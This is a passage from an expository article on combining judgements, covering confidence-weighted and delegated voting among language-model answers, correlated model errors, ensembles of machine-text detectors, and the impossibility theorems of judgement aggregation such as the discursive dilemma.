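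They compared this method with two others that started from the same seven-billion-parameter model. One rewarded only right answers, and the other also rewarded a stated confidence that matched the model's accuracy. The table gives average accuracy across their benchmarks, in per cent, with four to 32 answers per question.

| What the training rewarded | One answer | Majority vote | Confidence-weighted vote |
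|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.9 | 71.9 | 72.3 |
| Right answers and accurate stated confidence | 58.9 | 68.3 | 67.5 |
| Right answers and a wider gap in confidence | 62.7 | 73.3 | 74.8 |

Majority voting adds between nine and eleven points in every row. Confidence weighting then adds 1.5 points under the new method and 0.4 under ordinary training, but subtracts 0.8 when the weights come from stated confidence. Half of those stated confidences were 0.01 or lower, and many of the rest were near 0.5, so they barely separated one answer from another.

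A well-calibrated model can still give every answer the same confidence, in which case weighting votes by confidence doesn't change the result. Weights help only if right answers tend to receive higher confidence than wrong answers to the same question. Wang and colleagues explain their results this way. The gains were clearest on difficult mathematics benchmarks, where the samples disagreed more often.

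### Letting uncertain voters delegate

Sakai and colleagues use agreement among samples as the measure of confidence, and let uncertain voters pass part of their votes to others. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, answered each of the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, 128 times. They split the answers to each question into 16 groups of eight, and each group voted for its most frequent answer. A group kept its whole vote if its eight answers were all the same. Otherwise, it kept part and passed the rest to groups whose written reasoning resembled its own. Those groups divided what they received in the same way, until every share of a vote counted toward an answer.

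Delegation was right on 42.2 per cent of the questions, compared with 40.7 per cent for a majority of the 16 groups. At least one group had the right answer on 44.7 per cent, so no rule for choosing among their answers could score higher than that. On the 8,099 questions where the groups were not nearly unanimous, delegation corrected 366 wrong majorities and overturned 185 right ones.

Whether a minority wins depends on how much weight each side passes to the other. Suppose k groups favour one answer and m favour another, with k larger than m. Let r be the weight that a side delegates divided by the weight it keeps, and let λ be the share of its delegated weight that goes to the other side. If the groups on each side behave alike, the minority wins exactly when

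(k + m) × (r₁λ₁ − r₂λ₂) > k − m

where 1 marks the majority and 2 the minority. In one philosophy question, ten groups chose a wrong answer and six the right one. The ten delegated 2.49 times as much weight as they kept and sent 53 per cent of it across. The six delegated 2.06 times as much as they kept and sent 48 per cent across. The left side is then 16 × (1.33 − 0.99) = 5.4, which exceeds the margin of 4, so the minority won. The ten had reached their answer by unrelated arguments, while the reasoning of the six was similar.

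The formula describes two competing answers, so it applies directly to yes-or-no questions. It predicts which side wins but not which side is right. In an engineering question that split seven to seven, the groups with the wrong answer were more consistent, so delegation chose that answer. The method therefore does worst where Koriat found that people do, on questions where a shared mistake is more convincing than the truth.

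### Weights from accuracy or from agreement

A system can also weight each model by its general reliability. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan et al., 2026) shows that when models err independently, the best weights depend only on their accuracies. With two options, each model's weight is the log-odds of its accuracy.

The accuracies are often unknown because nobody has marked the answers. Ai and colleagues estimate them from how often the models agree, without asking the models to predict one another's answers. With two options, if models i and j are right with probabilities xᵢ and xⱼ and err independently, they agree with probability xᵢxⱼ + (1 − xᵢ)(1 − xⱼ). Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives (2xᵢ − 1)(2xⱼ − 1). Suppose models A and B agree on 74 per cent of questions, A and C on 66 per cent, and B and C on 62 per cent. The three products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the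 first two and dividing by the third gives (2x_A − 1)² = 0.64. Assuming every model does better than chance, A is right 90 per cent of the time, and the same method gives 80 per cent for B and 70 per cent for C.

Ai and colleagues estimate the accuracies from all the models' answers at once and use them as weights. They also designed a second rule, inverse surprising popularity, which needs no accuracy estimates. For each model, it uses how the others usually answer when that model gives a different answer. An answer therefore counts for more when it comes from a model whose answers tend to correlate with the others'. In a simulation with two options and four models that were right 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent of the time, a majority vote was right 85.1 per cent of the time, this rule 90.5 per cent and ideal weights 91.4 per cent.

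The gains were smaller with real models. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4. The first task is to judge which of two answers a person would prefer, and the second is to predict which women will drop out of a telephone health programme for mothers. Only the third task has four options.

| Task | Majority vote | Weights learned from agreement | Best single model |
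|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer (two options) | 72.2 | 73.7 | 73.1 |
| Dropping out (two options) | 85.2 | 85.8 | 85.3 |
| Exam questions (four options) | 89.3 | 90.4 | 91.0 |

Across 16 combinations of stronger and weaker models on the three tasks, the learned weights beat the majority in 47 of 48 cases.

The gain on the two-option tasks probably comes from breaking ties. With four models, a weighted vote can differ from a majority vote only on a two-two split or when one model outweighs the other three. On the preference task, GPT-4o was right 73 per cent of the time and Qwen2.5-14B 72 per cent, so their ideal weights are 0.99 and 0.94. Neither can outweigh the other three models, so the learned weights can't overturn a three-to-one majority unless the accuracy estimates are far off. With an odd number of similar models, the weights would change far fewer decisions.

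Estimating accuracy from agreement can overrate models that make the same mistakes. Suppose A and B share training data and agree on 84 per cent of questions instead of 74, although their accuracies are unchanged. The method would then estimate A's accuracy at 98 per cent, B's at 86 and C's at 67. The resulting weights let A decide every vote, whereas under the true weights B and C together narrowly outvote A. In a test with all eight models, including several from the same families, the learned weights still beat the majority on all three tasks. But they were right on only 72.4 per cent of the preference questions, down from 73.7 with four models. With ideal weights, adding models would never reduce accuracy.

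### Models that share their mistakes

Copies of one model are far from independent. Bertalanič and Fortuna use the effective-number formula, with ρ now the similarity of the agents' answers, to estimate how many independent agents a team is equivalent to. Thirty copies of Qwen2.5-7B that debated the hard exam questions were equivalent to 1.12 independent agents. Most of the similarity was there before the debate, since their first answers already had a ρ of about 0.97. Stronger models agreed even more. Five copies of Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length and answers 87 per cent of these questions correctly by itself, were equivalent to 1.02 independent agents.

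Debate makes the agents' answers even more similar. In teams of ten on the exam questions, an agent with a wrong answer switched 89 per cent of the time when most of its peers were right, and an agent with a right answer switched 60 per cent of the time when most were wrong. On the arithmetic problems, the rates were 79 and 24 per cent.

Mixing Qwen, Llama and Ministral models raised the limit on the number of effective agents from about 1.2 to 1.9 on the exam questions, but did not reliably improve accuracy. Mixed teams of 30 answered 44.5 per cent of the exam questions correctly, compared with 57.9 per cent for Qwen alone, presumably because the added models were weaker. On the arithmetic problems, the mixed teams did better, scoring 32.0 per cent against 26.4 per cent. The comparison is rough because the mixed teams answered fewer questions.

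A group can gain from a less accurate member if its mistakes differ from the others'. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, study true-or-false questions and prove that a group should choose its most accurate models if all errors are independent. When errors are correlated, the best choice also depends on how the models' mistakes overlap. In one medical example, a group of GPT-4o, Gemini, Claude and Llama models averaged 72 per cent accuracy and answered correctly by three votes to one. A group of mostly GPT models averaged 81 per cent but shared an error and answered incorrectly.

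Turkmen and colleagues also prove that adding models with equally correlated errors cannot push the error rate below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ)

where α is the accuracy of one model, ρ the correlation of the hidden noise behind the models' errors, and Φ⁻¹ undoes Φ. If each model is right 80 per cent of the time and ρ is 0.5, even an endless supply of them is wrong on 12 per cent of questions. With ρ at 0.2, the floor is 3 per cent.

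The floor on the error rate applies even to the best possible use of the votes, and it is the same whether agents threshold their beliefs before or after combining them. In the bell-curve model with shared noise, the error rate from adding the agents' signals approaches this floor as the number of agents grows, because averaging doesn't remove the noise they share. With enough models, rounding each opinion first therefore makes no difference to accuracy.

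Reading the models' reasoning can recover answers that neither kind of count would find. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) line up the agents' arguments step by step, and an auditing model compares the competing steps wherever the arguments differ. They trained this model on examples in which the more popular step was often wrong, so that it would not just follow the majority. Across four systems of cooperating agents, auditing raised average accuracy from about 56 per cent with majority voting to between 59 and 60 per cent. Asking a model to judge the answers without this structure did no better than voting.

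When a minority was right and the majority wrong, the auditor chose the right answer 65 per cent of the time on school mathematics problems and 82 per cent on a set of competition problems. A majority vote scores zero on such questions by definition. The overall gain of about three points is the fairer measure, because it also counts the cases where the auditor overturned a correct majority. The auditor's approach is close to merging the evidence before working out a probability, which Babic and colleagues recommend.

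### From multiple choice to yes or no

Most of these tests use questions with several options or open answers, where wrong votes can be split among many answers, which helps the right answer win. On the arithmetic problems, a single copy of Qwen2.5-7B was right 10 per cent of the time, while a vote among 30 copies that had each reconsidered their own answers was right 28 per cent of the time. The right number often won with few votes because the wrong votes went to many different numbers. On yes-or-no questions, all wrong votes go to the same answer, so a group whose members are usually wrong on a question will usually be wrong too.

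Agreement between models is also weaker evidence when a question has only two options. Suppose two independent models are each right 70 per cent of the time. On a yes-or-no question, they are both right 49 per cent of the time and both wrong 9 per cent, so an answer they share is right with probability 0.84. With four options and errors spread evenly among the three wrong ones, they are still both right 49 per cent of the time but agree on a wrong answer only 3 per cent, so a shared answer is right with probability 0.94.

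Confidence-weighted voting, as Wang and colleagues define it, gives each answer the sum of its supporters' confidences. On a yes-or-no question, no agent should be less than 0.5 confident in its own answer, so all the weights lie between 0.5 and 1. In the group with one agent at 0.95 and four at 0.45, yes gets 0.95 and no gets 4 × 0.55 = 2.2. The confident agent would lose even to two such opponents, 0.95 to 1.1, although it outweighs up to eight of them under the linear pool. Subtracting 0.5 from each confidence before adding makes the weighted vote reach the same decision as the linear pool. Without that step, confidence weighting on a yes-or-no question stays close to a plain majority vote, and gains measured on mathematics problems may not appear.

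Elahi and colleagues tested merging with pairs of open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on five benchmarks, one of which, BoolQ, asks yes-or-no questions. In each pair, both models answer, read each other's reasoning and answer again. A gate keeps a model's second answer only if its log-odds of being right have risen by more than a fitted amount. If the models agree, the system then adds their log-odds. If they disagree, it takes the more confident model's answer and subtracts the other's log-odds from that model's. On a yes-or-no question, this is multiplicative pooling with a prior of 0.5.

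On BoolQ, the F1 score, which accounts for both false positives and false negatives, changed by between −0.1 and +0.5 points compared with the better single model, depending on the confidence measure. This small change is unsurprising, since merging two opinions at a threshold of 0.5 only means following the more confident member. Unrestricted debate lowered F1 by 4.8 points, while a weighted vote over both models' first and second answers raised it by 0.7 to 1.3 points.

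Merging improved the probabilities much more than the answers. As the least confident answers were discarded step by step, the accuracy of the remaining answers averaged 7.6 to 11 points higher with merged confidence than with the better single model. This matters when a group may answer "I don't know" or when its threshold is well above 0.5.

The sum of the models' log-odds was too extreme because their evidence overlapped. Elahi and colleagues multiplied the sum by a fitted factor, which was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings and had a median of 0.65. For two models, multiplying the sum by 0.65 is the same as multiplying the average by 1.3, so if overlap is the only reason for the correction, a typical pair gave about as much evidence as 1.3 independent models. If both models put the probability of yes at 0.8, adding their log-odds gives 0.94, which passes a threshold of 0.9, but multiplying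 that sum by 0.65 lowers the probability to 0.86, below the threshold.

### Fourteen detectors of machine-written text

*FIBER* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger yes-or-no test, in which fourteen existing detectors judged whether a person or a machine wrote each of 32,000 texts. The texts were scientific writing, stories, news items and reviews, half written by people and half by four recent language models.

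The FIBER method mixes the two orders. One detector, Fast-DetectGPT, contributes its graded score, and each of the other 13 contributes a yes or no. The method adds three log-odds terms: the prior, the evidence from the score and the evidence from the pattern of 13 votes. It calculates the vote term with item response theory, a statistical model from educational testing, treating detectors as pupils and texts as exam questions. Because some texts mislead many detectors at once, the method computes how probable the whole pattern of votes is for a machine-written text and for a human one, averaging over the kinds of text that the detectors have already been run on. A group of detectors that usually fail together then counts for less than the same number of independent ones.

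The researchers fitted each method on four fifths of the texts and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating which fifth they held out. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two because half the texts were written by humans.

| Procedure | Accuracy | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of all 14 | 60.4% | 37% | 16% |
| Vote with learned weights | 59.7% | 26% | 7% |
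| FIBER | 62.0% | 54% | 30% |
| DetectGPT alone | 61.8% | 63% | 40% |
| Fast-DetectGPT alone | 58.7% | 30% | 13% |

FIBER was the most accurate, but it beat the best single detector by only 0.2 points. It may have beaten the majority vote partly because a majority was too high a quota. On average, the 14 detectors flagged 40 per cent of machine texts and 25 per cent of human ones. Under Marshall and colleagues' condition, a useful quota lies between those two rates, such as five votes out of 14, but a simple majority is above both. Learned weights made the problem worse, since the weighted vote flagged even fewer machine texts.

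Better quotas would have solved only part of the problem, because the detectors also shared errors. If 14 independent detectors all had these average rates, a quota of five would be right 72 per cent of the time, whereas the best method reached 62 per cent.

The detectors' reliability also changed with the kind of text. Rank had the highest F1 score on scientific texts, 0.79, but scored only 0.14 on reviews. FIBER's scores were steadier, between 0.55 and 0.75 in all four domains. On the combined texts, FIBER's merged probability ranked a randomly chosen machine text above a randomly chosen human one 66 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for Fast-DetectGPT's score.

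That advantage disappeared on new texts that the researchers had not used for fitting. Fast-DetectGPT alone ranked the pair correctly 92.2 per cent of the time, compared with 88.9 per cent for FIBER. A version of FIBER that re-estimated the typical scores from the new, unlabelled texts reached 91.1 per cent. Li and colleagues had learned from the old texts how much weight to give each detector's vote, and those weights did not fully carry over to the new ones.

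## Linked questions: what the judgement-aggregation theorems rule out

The detectors of machine-written text each had one question to answer about a text, but many groups face several questions at once, and some answers limit others. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, take an example from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant's behaviour broke it (q).

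| | Valid contract (p) | Breach (q) | Liable (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's views are consistent, but the court's majority votes contradict each other. The defendant is liable if the judges vote on the two premises and draw the conclusion from the results, but not if they vote only on the conclusion. Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox, and philosophers call the general problem the discursive dilemma.

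A group can even reject a conclusion unanimously when a majority accepts each of its premises. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees will give up a pay rise for a safety device only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these premises, so each premise passes by two votes to one, but all three employees reject the sacrifice.

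Such conflicts do not require unusual opinions. Suppose each judge is independently and equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of answers to p and q. A court of three then contradicts itself in 6 of the 64 possible combinations of the judges' opinions, about 9 per cent. In very large courts the figure approaches 25 per cent.

### Merging first does not remove the conflict

Combining beliefs first can also produce inconsistent decisions, even though it uses how sure each judge is, which voting discards. Suppose all three judges give p and q a probability of 0.6 each and treat them as independent, so they give "p and q" a probability of 0.36. Both the linear and the logarithmic pool leave these numbers unchanged, because the judges agree. With a threshold of 0.5, the court accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". Voting first gives the same result, because each judge would vote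 yes, yes and no.

This is the pattern of the lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg described in 1961. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999999 probability of losing. Someone who accepts every statement that probable accepts, for each ticket, that it will lose, while also being certain that some ticket will win. The same contradiction arises for any threshold t below 1 if the lottery has more than 1/(1 − t) tickets.

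Merging can still remove a conflict, but it can also create one. The table shows two invented courts with a threshold of 0.5. Each cell gives the probability a judge assigns, and the last two rows give the court's answer under each order of thresholding and merging.

| | Court A: p | q | p and q | Court B: p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
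| Judge 2 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Judge 3 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Majority vote | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Linear pool | 0.67: yes | 0.67: yes | 0.57: yes | 0.53: yes | 0.87: yes | 0.47: no |

In court A, the first judge is confident enough that the merged opinion accepts the conclusion as well as the premises, so merging removes the contradiction. In court B, the majority is consistent but the merged opinion is not, because the third judge's doubt lowers the average for "p and q" below the threshold but leaves the average for p just above it.

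Both orders can also give inconsistent answers in the same case. In Wang's example of the party and its experts on artificial intelligence, three experts give 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 to the first statement (it will outperform humans). They give 0.7, 0.4 and 0.7 to the second (if so, it will replace human workers) and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 to the third (it will replace them). The averages are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, so a party with a threshold of 0.5 accepts the first two statements but rejects the third, which follows from them. Applying the same threshold to each expert first and then taking a majority vote gives the same three answers.

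### Voters and possible worlds

The resemblance between the two failures has a mathematical basis, which *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs* (Dietrich and List, 2018) explains by comparing a committee with a single uncertain person. Each of three committee members accepts two of the statements p, q and r and rejects the third, and each member rejects a different one. Every statement then has two thirds of the votes, but nobody accepts all three. The uncertain person considers three possibilities, each with probability 1/3. In each possibility, a different statement is false and the other two are true. This person therefore gives each statement a probability of 2/3, but gives all three together a probability of 0.

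Each possible world takes the place of a voter. This correspondence is general, because vote shares obey the laws of probability as long as every voter answers every question consistently. For example, the shares for a statement and its negation add up to 1.

The two orders give the same result when every member is certain of an answer, since a linear pool of 0s and 1s is the share of yes votes. If the three judges in the first table are certain, the pool gives 2/3 for p, 2/3 for q and 1/3 for "p and q", and a threshold of 0.5 then gives the majority's answers. Combining first therefore also produces inconsistent answers in every discursive dilemma among such members.

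Pooling log-odds does not help either. Suppose each judge gives 0.97 to their own combination of answers and 0.01 to each of the other three. The logarithmic pool over the four combinations gives 0.62 for p, 0.62 for q and 0.31 for p and q together. Multiplicative pooling, with all four equally likely at the start, gives 0.66, 0.66 and 0.33 for the same three.

### List and Pettit's theorem on votes

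List and Pettit prove that no voting rule can avoid the problem in these examples if it has to meet three conditions. The rule must accept any combination of votes in which each member's own answers are consistent, complete (the member accepts each statement or its negation) and deductively closed. It must treat all members alike. It must also be systematic, meaning that the group's answer on a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, in the same way for every statement. If the agenda contains p, q, "p and q" and "not (p and q)", no such rule always gives group answers that are complete, consistent and closed.

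The court shows why. Judges 1 and 2 accept p, judges 1 and 3 accept q, and judges 2 and 3 accept "not both". If a rule treats members and statements alike, only the number of supporters matters, and each of these statements has two, so the court must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "not p", "not q" and "p and q", which is also a contradiction. The argument extends to any larger odd number of judges by adding pairs in which one judge accepts p, q and "p and q" and the other rejects all three. With an even number, the judges can split equally over p, and the rule must then accept both p and "not p" or neither.

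Voting on each statement does work under a condition List and Pettit call unidimensional alignment. It holds when the members can stand in a row so that, for every statement, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of members, the majority then agrees with the middle member on every statement, so the group is as consistent as that member. This works only if each member's own votes are consistent. The three judges who all hold 0.6, 0.6 and 0.36 agree completely, but each judge's votes still contradict one another.

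### From one set of probabilities to yes or no

Dietrich and List study the last step of combine-first, turning one set of probabilities into yes-or-no answers, on its own. They look for a rule that works for every coherent set of probabilities and always produces consistent and complete answers. The rule must be propositionwise, meaning that its answer on a statement depends only on that statement's probability. If all the probabilities are already 0 or 1, the rule must keep them as the answers.

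No rule meets these four conditions on what Dietrich and List call a non-trivial algebra. This is an agenda that contains the negation of each of its statements and the conjunction of any two, and covers more than a single uncertain question. Their proof supposes that such a rule exists. A group could then treat the share of members who accept each statement as its probability and apply the rule to these probabilities. This would give a voting rule that meets the matching conditions and treats all members alike. But an earlier theorem shows that the only voting rules that meet those conditions are dictatorships, which always copy the answers of one fixed member and so don't treat members alike.

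The same earlier theorem also implies Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about rankings. A voter who ranks three candidates is in effect answering yes or no to linked statements such as "x is preferable to y", and a cyclical ranking is an inconsistent set of answers.

Leaving a question open is not irrational, but Dietrich and List show that dropping the completeness condition gains very little. If the answers must be consistent and deductively closed but need not be complete, the only rule left is to accept exactly those statements with probability 1.

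This result is a problem for combine-first whichever pool the group uses, because the contradiction arises after the beliefs are merged. If all members agree on the probabilities in a lottery, the linear and logarithmic pools both return those probabilities, and any threshold below 1 leads to a contradiction when the lottery is large enough.

### From many sets of probabilities to yes or no

A group might try to avoid both theorems with a direct rule, which needs neither votes nor a group probability. For example, it could accept a statement if at least three members are above 0.6 and nobody is below 0.2. *Aggregating individual credences into collective binary beliefs* covers rules of every kind and assumes the following conditions:

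- The rule accepts any combination of coherent probabilistic opinions.
- If every member gives a statement a probability of 1, the group accepts it.
- If every member gives it a probability of 0, the group does not accept it.
- The rule is propositionwise, so the group's answer on a statement depends only on the members' probabilities for that statement.

Wang proves three results for agendas that form a non-trivial algebra. First, if the group's answers must also be deductively closed, the only rules left are oligarchies, in which the group accepts a statement exactly when every member of some fixed subgroup is certain of it. Second, if the rule must also treat all members alike, the subgroup must be the whole group, so the group accepts only what everyone is certain of (the triviality result). Third, if the answers must be complete and consistent, no rule remains (the impossibility result).

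Even a dictatorship fails in the third case. It works for votes because the dictator answers yes or no to everything, which gives the group a complete set of answers. But if the dictator gives a statement a probability of 0.5, they are certain of neither the statement nor its negation, so the group can't accept either.

The proof starts by showing that the group must use the same criterion for every statement. Suppose B follows from A, and each member gives A and B the same probability. If the group accepts A, closure requires it to accept B. The group must also accept A if it accepts B. Every member is certain that B is not true without A, so the group must accept "A or not B", which together with B implies A. The same pattern of opinions is therefore enough for accepting either statement. Wang then extends this to any two statements on the agenda by connecting them through others related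 in this way.

The next step lowers the standard for acceptance until it disappears. Suppose the group accepts a statement when one member, Carla, gives it 0.8 and everyone else is certain of it. Let A and B be two such statements, and suppose Carla is certain that at most one of them is false. She gives 0.2 to only A being false and 0.2 to only B being false, which leaves 0.6 for both being true. The group accepts A and B separately, so closure requires it to accept "A and B", to which Carla gives only 0.6. A probability of 0.6 from Carla is therefore enough for any statement when everyone else is certain. Repeating the argument lowers 0.6 to 0.2.

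A higher probability must also be enough, because the group has to accept any more probable statement that follows from one it accepts. Carla's 0.5 is therefore enough. She can give two statements 0.5 each and their conjunction 0, so the group must accept a statement that Carla rules out if everyone else is certain of it.

If the same holds for every other member, the group can accept a statement that only Carla rules out and another that only Dev rules out, and so accept their conjunction, which both of them rule out. Repeating this for every member leads the group to accept a statement that everyone gives a probability of 0, which the third condition forbids. So there must be members whose certainty the group always needs, and these are the oligarchs.

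The theorem on votes does not by itself imply this result, because votes are the special case in which every opinion is 0 or 1 and the theorem does not constrain a rule outside that case. The steps from 0.8 down to 0 extend the restriction to intermediate opinions.

### What a group has to give up

Threshold-first is propositionwise if it uses a fixed personal threshold and quota for each statement, because a member's vote on a statement then depends only on that member's probability for it. The linear pool with a fixed threshold is also propositionwise. On an agenda rich enough for the theorems to apply, every version of either procedure must therefore sometimes contradict itself or fail to accept something that follows from what it has accepted. The only exceptions are versions that require certainty from everyone or from a fixed subgroup. In those cases the two orders give the same rule,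 since an average of probabilities is 1 only if all of them are 1. Such a rule would be of little use, because three doctors who each put a diagnosis at 0.99 would never accept it as a group.

The logarithmic pool is not propositionwise in this sense, since the geologists' pooled probability of oil changed when they split the question into shallow and deep rock. Wang's theorems therefore do not apply to it, but the lottery argument does, because the final threshold still treats each statement separately.

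A group can avoid contradicting itself if it is willing not to accept everything its answers imply. The court contradicts itself when it accepts p, q and "not both". At most two of these can be true, so their probabilities add up to at most 2, and they can't all be above 2/3. Accepting only statements whose merged probability is above 2/3 therefore prevents the contradiction. In general, if the largest set of statements that contradict one another only when taken all together has k members, a threshold of (k − 1)/k is enough. For the million-ticket lottery, this threshold is just above 0.999999.

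Closure still fails at this threshold. If the court's probabilities are 0.8 for p, 0.8 for q and 0.64 for both, it finds that there was a valid contract and that there was a breach, but it reaches no answer on liability.

On linked questions, combine-first has a small advantage. Threshold-first needs both a personal threshold of at least 2/3 and a quota of more than two thirds of the members. With personal thresholds of 0.5, even a unanimity rule can give inconsistent results. If three judges each put p at 0.6, q at 0.6 and "both" at 0.36, they all vote yes on p, on q and on "not both". With a personal threshold of 2/3 but a simple majority, the original discursive dilemma returns. Combine-first needs only one threshold, so it can accept a statement that members put at 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5, while threshold-first with both requirements can't.

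Dietrich and List consider two responses the least unattractive. A group can weaken closure, which they think is unrealistic to demand on a large agenda because nobody sees all the implications of their beliefs. Or it can give up propositionwise decisions, for example by voting only on premises. Wang and Kim suggest studying groups that are required only to avoid accepting two statements that directly contradict each other, which any threshold of at least 0.5 on a merged opinion ensures.

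Propositionwise decisions are hard to defend on their own merits. If the judges' views on the contract and the breach bear on liability, it is strange to ignore them when deciding liability. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026), which proves a similar impossibility theorem for questions with more than two possible answers, makes this objection but gives protection against manipulation as the main reason to keep the condition. If the answer on liability depends on votes about the contract, a judge who wants the defendant found not liable may vote that the contract is invalid without believing it.

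This defence is stronger for votes than for averages. Protection also requires that the group's answer stay the same when a member switches to it, and averaging doesn't meet this requirement. In the article's example, half the members say 10 and half say 20, so the average is 15. If one member moves from 10 to 15, the average rises. A group that already uses a linear pool therefore gives up less by relaxing the condition.

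### Which agendas cause the trouble

The assumption that the statements form an algebra is demanding, because a court that asks about p, q and "p and q" may have no reason to ask about "p or q". Wang and Kim work out exactly how closely linked the statements must be for each theorem to hold.

The theorems describe the links between statements as chains of inference. One statement leads to another if the second follows from the first together with other statements on the agenda. Those other statements must be compatible with the first statement, and also with the second being false. For example, p leads to "not q" with the help of "not both p and q". A path is a chain of such steps. The table gives the condition for each result. The first two results also assume all four conditions listed above, and the third assumes all but the one about statements that everyone rules out.

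| Requirement on the group | Rules that remain | The agendas for which this holds |
|---|---|---|
| Closed answers | A fixed subgroup must be certain | A path runs from every statement to every other, and the agenda is even-negatable |
| Closed answers, members treated alike | Everyone must be certain | A path runs from every statement to its own negation |
| Complete and consistent answers | None | For at least one statement, paths run to its negation and back |

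An agenda is even-negatable if it contains a set of statements that is inconsistent only as a whole and becomes consistent when some even number of the statements are negated. Almost every agenda with linked statements is even-negatable. The exceptions contain only independent statements and combinations of them that use "not" and "if and only if".

None of the three results applies to the court's agenda of p, q, "p and q" and their negations. A path leads from p to "not q", then to "not both", and then, with the help of q, to "not p". But no path leads from a negative statement back to a positive one. Adding "p or q" to the agenda creates such a path, because "not p" together with "p or q" leads to q. The larger agenda has a path from every proposition to every other. It is also even-negatable, since p, q and "not both" become consistent when p and q are both negated. All three results therefore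 apply to it.

The smaller agenda only narrowly avoids the impossibility result. Wang and Kim give an example of a rule that still works there. Much like an extreme presumption of innocence, it answers no to each of p, q and "p and q" unless every member is certain that the statement is true. The rule is consistent, complete and fair to all members.

Even if each statement has its own threshold, the court can accept a statement only when its merged probability is 1. Let the thresholds on the merged probabilities be t₁ for p, t₂ for q and t₃ for "p and q". Since "p and q" can be exactly as probable as p, and accepting it commits the court to p, t₃ must be at least t₁. But if p and q only just pass their thresholds, the probability of "p and q" can be as low as t₁ + t₂ − 1. The court must still accept it, having accepted both p and q, so t₃ can be at most t₁ + t₂ − 1. Both conditions hold only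 if t₂ is 1, and the same argument with p and q swapped shows that t₁ is 1, which leaves the court free to choose only how readily it says no.

If the court instead requires the same criterion for every statement, as a single threshold and quota would imply, the exemption no longer applies. Wang and Kim show that the triviality result then holds on any agenda with three or more statements that are inconsistent only when all are taken together, such as p, q and "not both".

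The second and third results apply to an agenda of p, q and "p if and only if q", but the first does not. With three members, one surviving rule accepts a statement if all three are certain it is true, and also if the first two are certain it is false and the third is certain it is true. The rule is consistent and closed, but probably no group would want it.

### A single question

The links described above are absent when the agenda contains only one statement and its negation, or several logically independent statements. Dietrich and List note that threshold rules then meet all their conditions. A majority vote, a vote with a higher quota, a linear pool and a logarithmic pool can all give consistent answers to a single yes-or-no question. In these cases, the theorems therefore give no reason to prefer thresholding first or combining first, and the choice depends on accuracy, faulty confidence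 and strategic reporting.

The remaining difficulty is an exact tie. If every member gives p a probability of 0.5, every member also gives "not p" 0.5. A rule that applies the same criterion to both statements must then accept both or neither, so it can't be both complete and consistent. The impossibility result therefore holds even for a single question if the group uses one criterion for all statements.

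The remedy is to treat the two answers slightly differently. Dietrich and List's version accepts p if its probability is above t and "not p" if the probability of "not p" is at least 1 − t, so the answer at exactly t is no. A jury that acquits when it is evenly divided uses the same kind of default.

Ties are more common when members vote than when their opinions are averaged. If four members are each right 70 per cent of the time and err independently, they split two against two in about 26 per cent of cases. The average of four finely graded opinions will almost never be exactly 0.5.

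A question can also be linked to the group's earlier decisions. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes if it wins power, votes in June to raise defence spending, and must decide in September whether to cut other spending. The party faces only one question at each meeting, but if it also wants to avoid new borrowing, the first two decisions may already commit it to an answer in September that most of its members reject.

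## Procedures that keep linked decisions consistent

A group answering linked questions must choose the order in which it combines opinions, converts them to yes-or-no answers, and infers one answer from others. In the earlier example, three judges each assign a probability of 0.6 to a valid contract (p) and 0.6 to a breach (q) and treat the two as independent, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Order of operations | Liable? |
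|---|---|
| Each judge discretises p and q and infers a verdict, then the judges vote on liability | Yes |
| Each judge discretises p and q, the judges vote on each, then the court infers | Yes |
| The court merges the opinions, discretises p and q, then infers | Yes |
| Each judge infers 0.36 for liability and discretises it, then the judges vote | No |
| The court merges the opinions, infers 0.36 and discretises once | No |

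Because these judges agree, the verdict doesn't depend on when they combine their opinions, only on whether they turn their probabilities into yes-or-no judgements before or after inferring the conclusion. If their probabilities are calibrated, a yes verdict is wrong in 64 per cent of such cases. The problem grows with the number of premises. Ten independent premises with a probability of 0.9 each would easily pass the threshold, but all ten are true only 35 per cent of the time.

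The method of combining beliefs also matters when the judges disagree. Suppose one judge has p at 0.95 and q at 0.5, a second has the reverse, and both treat p and q as independent. Each puts liability at 0.475, so averaging their liability probabilities gives a no. If the court instead averages the premises first, it gets 0.725 for each, and multiplying these gives 0.53, a yes. The logarithmic pool over the four combinations of p and q avoids this conflict, since it gives 0.81 for each premise and 0.66 for both, whether the court multiplies before or after pooling.

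### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

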